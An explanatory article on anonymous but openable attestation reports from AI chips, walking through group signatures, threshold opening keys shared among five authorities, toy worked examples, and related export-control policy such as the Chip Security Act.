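# Conditional de-anonymization of AI chips through threshold opening authorities

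## Why an AI chip might report anonymously and still be identifiable

Conditional de-anonymization of AI chips is a proposed way to check what AI hardware is doing without routinely identifying each machine. An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA, the largest maker. Under the proposal, each chip would regularly send out a chip report, a signed statement about its configuration, location or activity. Anyone could check that the report came from a genuine registered chip, but finding out which chip sent it would require a secret key held by a designated authority, called the opener. Using the key to identify the chip is called "opening" the report.

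Suppose, here and in later sections, that 100,000 registered chips each send one report an hour, which makes 2.4 million reports a day and 876 million a year. Five organisations, the key holders, each have one share of the opening key. Any three of them can open a report together, but no two can. This is called a 3-of-5 threshold. An investigation can still go ahead if two key holders refuse or lose their shares, but someone who wants to open reports illicitly has to corrupt or rob three.

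### Keys, signatures and proofs

Public-key encryption uses a pair of matching keys, and the owner publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. A chip can therefore encrypt something for the opener without first sharing a secret with it.

To make a digital signature, the owner of a secret key uses it to compute a short string from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the string, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A successful check shows only that someone holding the secret key signed the message, so people also need a certificate to identify the signer. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party they already trust, that a given public key belongs to a given person or device.

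A zero-knowledge proof shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colours without revealing which is red. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is under one in a million, so twenty correct answers should convince your friend. Similarly, a chip can prove that it has a signing key certified by the issuer without revealing the key or the certificate. The issuer is the party that admits chips to the group, in practice probably the chip maker.

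### How a chip attests

In attestation, hardware uses a key held inside it to prove that a statement, such as a chip report, is genuine. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already do this, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of those GPUs, describes the steps.

Each GPU has its own secret key fused into the hardware, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the code changes. It combines the fused key with these measurements to derive a second pair of keys, and the fused key signs a certificate for the new pair. The derived secret key then signs the reports.

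The verifier, the party checking a report, first validates a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the report. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of one component, and the verifier compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The verifier also supplies a fresh random number, which the signed report must include, so nobody can reuse an old report.

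Chip reports are attractive for governance because the evidence comes from the chip and not from the company running it, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The evidence can be trusted only if the secret key stays in the chip and the maker built the hardware honestly. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is difficult to audit.

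Under this scheme, each chip has a unique device certificate, so a verifier who checks two reports from one GPU sees the same certificate twice. The results also contain an identifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the output, lists a "Universal Entity Id" field alongside the hardware model and driver version. The oldest format also includes the GPU's unique ID number.

### What a named report gives away

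Someone who collects named reports from the 100,000 chips for one day has 24 from each. Counting the distinct identifiers at a site gives the size of the fleet there, and sales records link the identifiers to customers. Over a few months, the same identifiers show when chips move between sites or a whole cluster stops reporting during a refit, and the driver versions show who is slow to install updates. This information would be useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and they could get it without seeing what the chips are computing.

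Some governance proposals would make chips identifiable on purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses an international registry in which every advanced chip has a physical identifier, so that policymakers know how much computing power various actors possess. It also suggests that tracking could be limited to chips, or quantities of chips, that raise fewer privacy concerns for individuals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argues that verification has to protect user data and intellectual property, and warns that some designs could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips.

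The case for anonymity depends on who receives the reports. It looks fairly weak if they only ever go to one trusted domestic regulator, since most of these chips belong to large companies, the maker knows where it shipped them, and an investigator looking for smuggled chips wants names. It is much stronger if the reports go to several governments that distrust each other, or if a foreign cloud company would be giving another country a live map of its data centres.

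### Named, unlinkable and openable reports

In the simplest arrangement, every report names its chip. This gives the most accountability possible, but privacy then depends on how the recipients behave, which is why some proposals would give the data to a trusted third party.

At the other extreme, nobody can ever link a report to a chip. A crude way to achieve this is to put the same secret key in every chip. *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) points out that one compromised key can then ruin the whole scheme. A thief who extracted the key from one of the 100,000 chips could forge reports for all of them, and the issuer could not block the compromised chip without blocking the other 99,999.

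Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) avoids this. It is part of the specification for Trusted Platform Modules, the small security chips in most modern PCs. Each device has its own key and, when it joins, obtains a credential from the issuer that works like an anonymous certificate. With each later signature, it proves in zero knowledge that it has such a credential. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) describes an optional value called the basename, which goes into the signature. Two signatures from the same device are visibly linked if they share a basename, but not otherwise.

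The option to link reports matters for counting chips. If reports were completely unlinkable, an operator could sell 1,000 chips on the black market and have the remaining ones send extra reports to replace the missing ones. If every chip had to use the current hour as its basename, two reports from one chip in the same hour would be linked, while its reports from different hours would stay unlinked. This follows from how DAA works, but it is an extrapolation and not a tested design for AI chips.

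Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is related to DAA but has a stronger way to revoke devices. The issuer can blacklist a signature that looks suspicious, and every device must then prove in zero knowledge that it did not produce that signature. The device that produced it cannot do so, and verifiers reject it from then on without learning which device it is.

Neither DAA nor EPID has an opener. Suppose a report proves that a registered chip is running in a country where export rules forbid it. Under DAA, officials know that someone broke the rules but have no way to follow up. Under EPID, they can reject the chip's future reports, but they can't find out who bought it or who else got chips from the same dealer.

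Openable reports are meant for this case. They are anonymous by default, but the opener can name the chip behind any one of them. They use group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which the manufacturer equips each glucose meter with its own signing key, a hospital server checks all readings against a single public key, and an ethics board can unmask a device if there is an anomaly or abuse. In the running example, GPUs take the place of the glucose meters, and the five key holders take the place of the ethics board.

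One drawback of openable reports is that the opening key works on all 876 million reports a year, not just the suspicious ones. That standing power invites the objections raised against the Clipper chip, the US government's telephone encryption scheme of the 1990s. Opening also can't identify a chip that has stopped reporting, such as one that a smuggler has unplugged and shipped abroad. With the hourly basename, officials would see 99,999 reports where they expected 100,000. To find the missing chip by cryptography alone, the key holders would have to open all the other reports from that hour, which would defeat the purpose of anonymous reporting. Openable reports are therefore useful when a chip keeps reporting and reports something forbidden, but inspectors still have to visit and count chips to find out which ones are missing.

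### Where practice stands

In practice, chips identify themselves when they report. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency. It covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about the size of the fleet in the running example. The announcement gives no start date. The service was originally optional, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

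Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on the machine that hosts the GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the program sends health data to the company's cloud service and collects signed measurements from each GPU. A separate NVIDIA service compares the measurements with reference values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. The tool monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but this cryptographic check, called attestation, doesn't work on Hopper, the oldest of the three.

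The tool estimates location partly from the delay in communications between the machines and NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes two milliseconds for the round trip cannot have come from more than about 200 kilometres away. Slow networks make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. Even at that accuracy, if only one registered data centre stands within the 20 miles, a report with a perfectly anonymous signature would still reveal the site and probably the customer. Designers would also have to coarsen the location, perhaps to the country.

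The Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill, may make chip tracking a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the bill at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. A further rule would require reports to the government whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Rehman objects that the audits need not be random and that better mechanisms might take four years to become mandatory.

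As of 8 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, and its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill a few days earlier, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill text released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. Their article does not name the Act, and the final wording may differ from the March version.

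The March passages that Rehman quotes do not require every routine report to name its chip. A scheme with anonymous reports might therefore qualify if the key holders could open a report and identify the chip when its location looks wrong. But another clause would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and with that record the department would have little reason to keep the reports anonymous.

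A search in December 2026 found no published AI-chip proposal that specifies an opener, though the search was not exhaustive and one may exist. The closest proposals have some of the parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips sign certificates about how they produced a model or an output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers fitting existing chips with a separate secure processor that attests their location, and estimates that development would take one to two years and production and fitting another year. Such a processor might also be a convenient place for an anonymous signing key, since the AI chip would not need a redesign. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Those for monitoring include billing records, identity checks on cloud customers, power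 metering and on-chip counters of operations, none of which pairs anonymity with an opener. According to Ansari, international proposals depend on privacy-preserving verification, which does not yet exist in a form fit for governance.

Anonymous reporting from large numbers of GPUs looks affordable. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee et al., 2025) describes a system that collects performance data for chip designers without revealing who sent it. Each GPU's data is encrypted before it is sent, one server adds up the encrypted figures, and a second server, run by the chip designer, decrypts only the totals. The data travels over Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address, with a new route for every transmission. An anonymous chip report would need similar protection, because the address alone could identify the operator. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, one server costing about $6,000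 a year was enough, and programs ran 0.045% slower on average. The design assumes that the two servers follow the rules and don't collude. It guarantees that neither can determine whether a particular user contributed, which rules out an opener who could identify the sender.

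## How a group signature hides the chip and lets an opener name it

A group signature lets one party, the opener, identify the sender, which Penrose does not. Schneier (1996) retells Chaum's original example of an office printer in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Each department of a company has its own printer, which must check that a user belongs to the department without learning who the user is. If someone prints far too much, the director must be able to identify and bill them.

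The simplest scheme Schneier describes needs only ordinary signatures. A trusted arbitrator generates many key pairs, gives each member a different list of secret keys, and publishes all the public keys in random order. The arbitrator keeps a private record of which member holds each key. Members sign with a key from their own list, and the arbitrator opens a signature by looking up its key in the record.

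This would be clumsy for chips. A chip that used a fresh key for every hourly report would need 8,760 keys a year, and the public list for 100,000 chips would have 876 million entries. If chips reused keys, anyone could link the reports that shared one. Worse, the arbitrator knows every secret key and can forge a report from any chip. Later schemes give each chip a single signing key, and one short public key is enough to check reports from the whole fleet.

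### The usual recipe

Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi set out the common design in general form in *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003). When a chip joins, the issuer certifies its signing key. To sign a report, the chip encrypts its certificate with the opener's public key. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains a valid certificate and that the chip knows the matching secret key. In their version, the chip also encrypts an ordinary signature on the report. They meant to show that secure group signatures can exist, and their construction is too slow to use.

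The opener needs the ciphertext to identify the chip. The verifier can't decrypt it, so without the proof a chip could encrypt gibberish or another chip's certificate undetected. The encryption also has to be randomised, because otherwise a chip would produce the same ciphertext every hour and anyone could link its reports.

In early schemes one manager both admitted members and opened signatures. Later ones split the job. As *Fully Anonymous Group Signatures Without Random Oracles* (2007) explains, the issuer enrols members but cannot trace signatures, and the opener opens signatures but cannot enrol anyone. For chips, the division would look like this:

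| Party | Holds | Can do or learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Issuing key; register of certificates and chips | Admits chips, but cannot tell which chip signed a report |
| Chip | Its signing key and certificate | Signs reports |
| Verifier | Group public key | Learns that some registered chip signed the report |
| Opener | Opening key; access to the register | Learns which chip signed a report it opens, but cannot admit chips |

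### Encrypting a certificate by hand

With ElGamal encryption, a standard kind of public-key encryption, a chip can hide the same certificate differently each time. In this toy version, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The opener picks the secret number 6 and publishes h = 18, the remainder of 2^6 = 64. Suppose the chip's certificate is A = 9.

The chip picks a random number, say 3, and computes two values:

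- T1 = 2^3 = 8
- T2 = 9 · 18^3 = 2

We can check the second with remainders after division by 23. Since 18^2 = 324 leaves 2, 18^3 leaves the same remainder as 2 · 18 = 36, which is 13. Then 9 · 13 = 117 leaves 2. The number 13 masks the certificate.

The opener sees only the pair (8, 2) but can compute the same mask by raising 8 to its secret power, 6. Here, 8^2 leaves 18 and 8^4 leaves 2. Multiplying these gives 36, so 8^6 leaves 13. The masks match because (2^3)^6 equals (2^6)^3. To remove the mask, the opener finds the number that leaves 2 when multiplied by 13, which is 9.

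An hour later the chip picks 4 instead of 3 and sends (16, 13). The opener gets 9 again, but the pairs (8, 2) and (16, 13) look unrelated to an outsider. With numbers this small, an outsider could find the opener's secret by trying every power of 2. Real schemes use groups with around 2^255 elements, where no known method can find the secret fast enough on an ordinary computer. Quantum computers would make finding it feasible, which matters for reports archived for decades.

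### The Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme

*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presents a compact, fast version of this construction. One of its two motivating examples was a security chip in a PC that attests to the machine's software without revealing which machine it is. The other was cars that broadcast safety messages, where each signature had to be under 250 bytes.

Their scheme relies on a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two groups and multiplies their exponents, so that e(P^m, Q^n) = e(P, Q)^(mn). This lets people check a relation between two secret exponents without seeing either.

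At setup, everyone agrees on public elements g1 and g2. The issuing key is a secret number γ, and the matching public value is w = g2^γ. The opening key is a pair of secret numbers, ξ1 and ξ2. The public elements u, v and h are chosen to fit them:

u^ξ1 = v^ξ2 = h

When a chip joins, the issuer picks a random number x and computes

A = g1^(1/(γ+x))

The chip's key is the pair (A, x), and A serves as the certificate for x. Raising A to the power x + γ gives back g1. Only someone who knows γ can make new pairs like this, and having many existing pairs doesn't help. That is the "strong Diffie–Hellman assumption", which nobody has proved but which the scheme depends on. Anyone who sees a pair can check it without knowing γ, by testing whether

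e(A, w · g2^x) = e(g1, g2)

The second input on the left equals g2^(γ+x), so its exponent cancels the 1/(γ+x) in A.

To sign, the chip can't simply reveal A and x. It picks two random numbers, a and b, and encrypts A:

- T1 = u^a
- T2 = v^b
- T3 = A · h^(a+b)

This resembles ElGamal but uses two random numbers instead of one, because the pairing can make one insufficient. Suppose a chip used plain ElGamal and sent T1 = g^a and T2 = A · h^a. In some pairing groups, an outsider could test a guess at the certificate A by checking whether e(T1, h) equals e(g, T2/A). Both sides equal e(g, h)^a if the guess is right, so someone with a list of all 100,000 certificates could try each one and name the chip. No such test is known when two random numbers are attached to different bases, u and v. The scheme's second unproved assumption, called "decision linear", is that no such test exists.

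#### Proving it without showing it

The chip must now prove that T1, T2 and T3 hide a valid certificate. The technique is easiest to see with a single secret. In the toy example, T1 = 2^3 = 8, and the chip must prove that it holds the exponent 3 without revealing it.

The chip picks a random mask, say 5, and computes R = 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. It then hashes the report together with T1 and R to get a challenge number c. If c is 4, the chip's response is s = 5 + 4 · 3 = 17. The verifier checks that 2^17 and T1^4 · R leave the same remainder. On the left, 2^17 = 131,072 leaves 18. On the right, 8^4 leaves 2, and 2 · 9 = 18.

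The response doesn't reveal the exponent because the mask is random and unknown. Real schemes also reduce the response to a remainder, so its size reveals nothing. The chip can't choose a convenient challenge because c comes from a hash that includes R. The hash also includes the report, so the proof is valid only for that report, which makes it a signature.

The full proof does the same for five secret values at once: a, b, x, and the products x·a and x·b. The main equation is the certificate test above with T3/h^(a+b) in place of A, and the others ensure that the chip used the same a, b and x throughout. The signature has nine parts: T1, T2, T3, the challenge c and five responses. The verifier uses them to recompute the R values, repeats the hash, and accepts if the result equals c.

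The masks must never repeat. If the toy chip used the mask 5 again for a report whose challenge was 7, its response would be 5 + 7 · 3 = 26. Anyone could then divide the difference between the two responses, 26 − 17 = 9, by the difference between the two challenges, 7 − 4 = 3, to get the secret exponent, 3. In the real scheme, a chip whose random number generator repeated all its values on two different reports would reveal its whole key (A, x). Boneh and colleagues use this calculation in their security proof to show that anyone who can sign must know a valid key. An AI chip that reports anonymously therefore needs a very reliable source of randomness inside its hardware.

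#### Opening a report

The opener first checks the signature and then computes

A = T3 / (T1^ξ1 · T2^ξ2)

This works because T1^ξ1 = u^(a·ξ1) = (u^ξ1)^a = h^a, and likewise T2^ξ2 = h^b. Their product is h^(a+b), which is the mask in T3. In the running example, the five key holders would have shares of ξ1 and ξ2, and three of them would do this calculation together.

The result is a number, so the opener still needs the issuer's register to find out which chip it belongs to, and sales records to find the buyer. The register gives only limited protection if someone steals the opening key. The thief could recover A from every report and sort a year's 876 million reports into 100,000 piles, one for each chip. If the thief then learned which chip sent one report, they would know which chip sent the whole pile. An honest opener may also want to find the other reports from one suspicious chip. *Traceable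 Signatures*, by Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, points out that with an ordinary group signature, the only way to find one member's signatures is to open everyone's.

#### Joining without giving the issuer a copy

In the basic version, the issuer creates the chip's complete key, so it could sign reports in the chip's name. Boneh and colleagues sketch a fix, and Delerablée and Pointcheval (2006) develop it fully in *Dynamic Fully Anonymous Short Group Signatures*. The chip adds its own secret number y, and the certificate covers both x and y.

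1. The member picks y and sends the issuer a commitment, a value that fixes y without revealing it, along with a proof that it formed the commitment correctly.
2. The issuer picks x, computes the certificate A from x and the commitment, and sends A with a proof that it knows the matching x.
3. The member signs A with a separate long-term key that people already know belongs to it.
4. The issuer stores this signature in the register and sends x.

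The signature in the third step means the member can't later deny that A is its certificate. A GPU already has a suitable long-term key fused into its hardware, so chips could perhaps join this way at the factory or when they first start up. Nobody seems to have tried this. Joining this way would protect the chip from a dishonest issuer only if the maker had no copy of the fused key and the chip generated y itself.

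#### Removing a chip

If someone extracts a chip's key, the issuer has to exclude that chip without disturbing the others. In Boneh and colleagues' method, the issuer publishes the revoked chip's key. Everyone uses it to calculate a new group public key, and each remaining chip updates its own certificate. The update formula divides by the difference between the chip's x and the revoked x. This difference is zero for the revoked chip, so it can't update its certificate.

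The drawback for a large fleet is that revoking one chip forces the other 99,999 to update, and the register must change with them. The revocation must also reach all verifiers at the same time, since anyone who reads the published key could use it to fool a verifier with an old list. An alternative is to send revocation messages only to verifiers, so chips keep their keys. Retired and broken chips raise the same issue as stolen keys. *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2016) examines the security definitions for groups that members can leave as well as join.

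### Three definitions of security

Early papers described security in phrases such as "identifying the signer is hard for everyone but the manager". Bellare and colleagues complained in 2003 that such phrases don't specify what an attacker is allowed to do, such as see other reports being opened or steal keys from some of the chips. They defined security using games between an attacker and a referee. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more often than by luck.

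In the anonymity game, the attacker gets every chip's secret key and can ask the opener to open any signature. It then names two chips and a report, and the referee has one of the two, chosen at random, sign the report. The attacker can request more openings, though not of this signature, before guessing which chip signed. A scheme passes if the attacker can't guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Because the attacker already has every chip's key, passing also means that someone who steals a chip's key next year can't use it to find that chip's reports from this year.

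In the traceability game, the attacker gets the opening key, takes over as many chips as it wants, and can obtain signatures from the rest. It wins if it produces a valid signature that nobody can open, or one that opens to a chip that it hasn't taken over and that never signed the report.

The 2003 definitions assume that the group is fixed and that a trusted party hands out all the keys. This doesn't suit a chip maker that ships new products every month. A 2004 sequel with the same main title, *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang), covers groups that members join over time. *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues) restates the model in full. The model separates the issuer from the opener and requires the opener to accompany each opening with a proof that anyone can check.

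The model keeps versions of the first two games and adds a third, non-frameability, in which the attacker controls both the issuer and the opener. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature and a convincing proof of opening that attribute a report to an honest chip that never signed it. This game formalizes a ban on false openings, at least when the named chip is honest.

The three guarantees depend on different parties being honest. Anonymity requires an honest opener, as Ghadafi notes in *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures*, but it holds even if the issuer is corrupt. Traceability holds even if the opening key is stolen, but it requires an honest issuer, since a dishonest one could admit chips that don't exist. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) show in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* that traceability guarantees considerably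 less when either authority is dishonest. Only non-frameability is designed to hold when both the issuer and the opener are dishonest.

The basic 2004 scheme falls short on two of these. It isn't non-frameable, because the issuer knows every chip's key. Its designers also proved anonymity only against attackers who never see a report opened. They argued this was reasonable because access to the opening key would be carefully controlled. Delerablée and Pointcheval object that openings are expected to happen, and that the formal guarantee no longer holds after the first one.

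The objection is a good one for AI chips, since the point of the scheme is that reports can be opened. But it isn't yet a practical attack. The encryption alone can be broken by someone who can get altered ciphertexts decrypted, but the opener in the 2004 scheme checks the zero-knowledge proof before decrypting anything, so an attacker would first have to forge a proof for the altered ciphertext. A designer starting today would still do better to pick a scheme with the full guarantee, because it adds almost no overhead. Delerablée and Pointcheval's own scheme meets all three definitions, and its signatures are slightly shorter.

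None of the games covers a key that has been extracted from its chip. If an operator extracted a key and used it to sign false reports on a laptop, the opener would name the chip the key came from, and this would count as a correct opening under the definitions.

### Size and speed

A signature in the 2004 scheme would take 336 bytes at today's usual level of security, where the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. This total is calculated from the sizes in *AVPKEET* (2026), a paper on comparing encrypted data. With BLS12-381, a common choice of pairing groups, T1, T2 and T3 would take 48 bytes each and the other six numbers 32 bytes each. The 2004 scheme's security proof uses a map between the two groups that BLS12-381 doesn't provide, so someone would have to adapt the proof.

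Signatures in older schemes are smaller mainly because the security was weaker. Delerablée and Pointcheval gave a size of 1,444 bits, or about 181 bytes, in 2006. Boneh and colleagues gave 192 bytes, with security about equal to a 1,024-bit RSA key, which is too weak for a new system. Both schemes' security proofs treat the hash function as perfectly random. A 2007 scheme by Jens Groth avoids this assumption, but Sakai and colleagues put its signatures at one or two kilobytes.

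Any of these signature sizes would be manageable. At 336 bytes per signature, each chip would send about 8 kilobytes a day, and the whole fleet about 294 gigabytes a year. At two kilobytes per signature, the fleet's yearly total would be under two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Signing takes eight exponentiations, compared with about one for an ordinary elliptic-curve signature. It takes no pairings, because the chip can compute the ones it needs once and store them. A search found no published timing for a group signature on an AI chip's security processor, and the measurements in *AVPKEET* come from a 32-core AMD processor, so they are a poor guide to the speed of a small embedded one. But a chip that reports once an hour has 450 seconds for each exponentiation, which should be enough for even a very slow security processor.

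Speed is therefore probably not the obstacle, but it is less clear whether existing security processors can run the scheme at all. Their cryptographic hardware may support only standard signature algorithms, in which case the maker would have to add pairing-group arithmetic in firmware, find memory for it, and protect it against attackers who measure power use or timing. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 has a protected environment on the AI chip itself, but attestation still needs development before governance can rely on it, and anonymous signing would add to that work.

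Checking a report requires the verifier to compute six exponentiations, some of them combined, and one pairing. If this took 10 milliseconds, a single processor core could check a day's 2.4 million reports in under seven hours. Opening a report also requires two more exponentiations and a lookup. At 10 milliseconds per report, someone with the complete opening key could open a whole year of reports in about a day on 100 cores, so the computation required would not prevent mass opening.

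## Splitting the opening key among several holders

Splitting the opening key prevents any one organisation from carrying out such a mass opening alone. Each chip still signs its own reports, and only opening requires several parties. In a threshold signature scheme, by contrast, several parties must cooperate to sign, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) explains.

### Sharing a secret number

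Adi Shamir's 1979 method encodes a secret as a point on a curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. For a 3-of-5 threshold, a dealer picks a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the secret and gives each of the five holders its height at a different nonzero x.

In the toy ElGamal example, the opener's secret was the exponent 6. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so exponents can be reduced to their remainders after division by 11. Suppose the dealer's parabola is

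f(x) = 6 + 4x + 4x²

The holders' shares are f(1) = 3, f(2) = 8, f(3) = 10, f(4) = 9 and f(5) = 5. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by computing

3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 9 − 24 + 10 = −5

and adding 11 to get 6. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 come from a standard interpolation formula and depend only on which holders take part. Holders 3, 4 and 5 would use 10, −15 and 6, and they also get −5.

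Two shares reveal nothing about the secret. For each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one parabola fits that secret and the two holders' points, so all 11 remain equally likely.

Three holders who pool their shares can work out the whole parabola, including the other two shares. *A Cryptographic Study of Some Digital Signature Schemes* describes the same problem for threshold signatures, where any t colluding holders can impersonate any other set. A log entry that lists holders 1, 4 and 5 as having opened a report should therefore include a signature from each of them, made with that holder's own ordinary key.

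### Opening without rebuilding the key

If three holders sent their shares to one machine, that machine would have the complete key and could then open every other ciphertext. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder apply its share to one ciphertext and send back only the result.

Take the toy ciphertext (8, 2), whose mask was 8^6 = 13. Holder 1 computes 8^3, which leaves 6. Holder 2 computes 8^8, which leaves 4, and holder 3 computes 8^10, which leaves 3. Anyone can combine these partial results by using the multipliers as exponents:

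6^3 · 4^(−3) · 3^1 = 13

We can check this using remainders after division by 23: 6^3 · 3 = 648 leaves 4, 4^3 = 64 leaves 18, and 18 · 13 = 234 leaves 4. Removing the mask gives the certificate 9, as before. Nobody has computed the secret 6, and the partial results don't help open any other report.

The 2004 scheme has two secret exponents, ξ1 and ξ2, so each holder has a share of both and raises T1 to its share of ξ1 and T2 to its share of ξ2. Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn call this step straightforward in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, since decryption consists only of exponentiations.

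Every holder should check the group signature for itself before it responds, because anyone can disguise an ElGamal ciphertext without changing the certificate it encrypts. For example, multiplying 8 by 2 and 2 by 18, modulo 23, turns (8, 2) into (16, 13). Someone with permission to open one report could submit a disguised ciphertext from another. The chip's proof covers both the ciphertext and the report, so a holder who checks it will notice the switch.

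Threshold decryption also lets each participating holder see how many openings it is helping with. Opening one day's reports would require three holders to return 2.4 million partial results each, and an honest holder could refuse long before reaching that number.

*Who let the DOGS out* (Dehez-Clementi, Deneuville and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme, designed for vehicles, that divides the opening key among the participants. To open a signature, the participants add their shares together one after another, and the last one publishes the complete key on a blockchain. Anyone can then check the opening and decrypt all the other signatures made under that key. If the GPU fleet used one key for a year, a single justified opening would let any outsider sort that year's reports by chip.

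### Catching a false partial result

A dishonest holder can frame another chip as well as block an opening. Suppose holder 3 waits until the others have sent 6 and 4, and then sends 9 instead of 3. The calculation now gives the certificate 3 instead of 9, so the key holders accuse the wrong chip. Holder 3 can choose which chip to frame by working backwards from that chip's certificate to the number it needs to send.

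The usual defence is the Chaum–Pedersen proof, which shows that two numbers were computed with the same secret exponent. Each holder has a public verification key, which is 2 raised to its share. Holder 2's share is 8, so its key is 2^8, which leaves a remainder of 3. The holder must prove that the same exponent turns 2 into 3 and 8 into 4, its partial result.

1. Holder 2 picks a random mask, say 4, and computes R1 = 2^4 = 16 and R2 = 8^4, which leaves 2.
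2. It hashes all the public values to get a challenge, say 2, and computes the response 4 + 2 · 8 = 20, which leaves 9 after division by 11.
3. The verifier checks that 2^9 equals R1 · 3^2 (both leave 6) and that 8^9 equals R2 · 4^2 (both leave 9).

A false partial result would have a different exponent, so a single response could satisfy both equations for at most one value of the challenge. The chance of drawing that value is negligible in groups of realistic size. The holder computes two more exponentiations to produce the proof, and the verifier computes four to check it.

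Ghadafi's scheme uses pairings instead of these proofs. The holder's verification key lies in the second pairing group, and anyone can check a partial result by comparing a pairing of it with a pairing of the ciphertext and that key. But with the pairing groups assumed earlier, a signature in the shorter of Ghadafi's two versions would take about 3.3 kilobytes, ten times as much as in the 2004 scheme. Most of the extra length is needed for a security proof that doesn't treat the hash function as perfectly random. That proof may justify the length, but faster opening alone would not, because openings should be rare, while every report has to carry the longer signature.

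### Making the key without a dealer

Shamir's dealer knows the secret. In Ghadafi's definitions a trusted party hands out the opening keys, and if that party kept a copy, the threshold would protect nobody. With distributed key generation, the holders create the key together and it never exists in one place. Gennaro and colleagues describe the steps for an issuing key, and they work for a simple opening key too:

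1. Each holder picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to the matching public value.
2. When all the commitments are in, the holders reveal the public values. Each then acts as the dealer for its own number and sends every holder a share of it.
3. Each holder adds up the shares it has received, which gives its share of the total. The product of the public values is the public key.
4. Each holder proves in zero knowledge that it knows its share.

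For example, five holders might pick 3, 9, 1, 10 and 5. These sum to 28, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Their public values are 8, 6, 2, 12 and 9, whose product reduces to 18, the public key from the toy example. Without the commitments, the last holder could see the others' values before choosing its own, and so steer the key.

A holder can also use Paul Feldman's method to check that a share is genuine. For the parabola 6 + 4x + 4x², the dealer publishes 2^6, 2^4 and 2^4 modulo 23, which are 18, 16 and 16. Holder 2, whose share is 8 (30 modulo 11), checks that 2^8 equals 18 · 16^2 · 16^4 modulo 23, where both are 3.

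If a check fails, Gennaro and colleagues' protocol stops, so one saboteur can block it. This is tolerable at setup, when the other holders can start again without the saboteur. Dehez-Clementi and colleagues have holders post complaints, with evidence, on a public ledger for the other holders to judge.

Unlike in the toy example, the holders in the 2004 scheme must compute v = h^(1/ξ2) although none of them knows ξ2, because the scheme's public elements must satisfy u^ξ1 = v^ξ2 = h. They can do this with the method for inverting a shared secret described below, and they need it only once.

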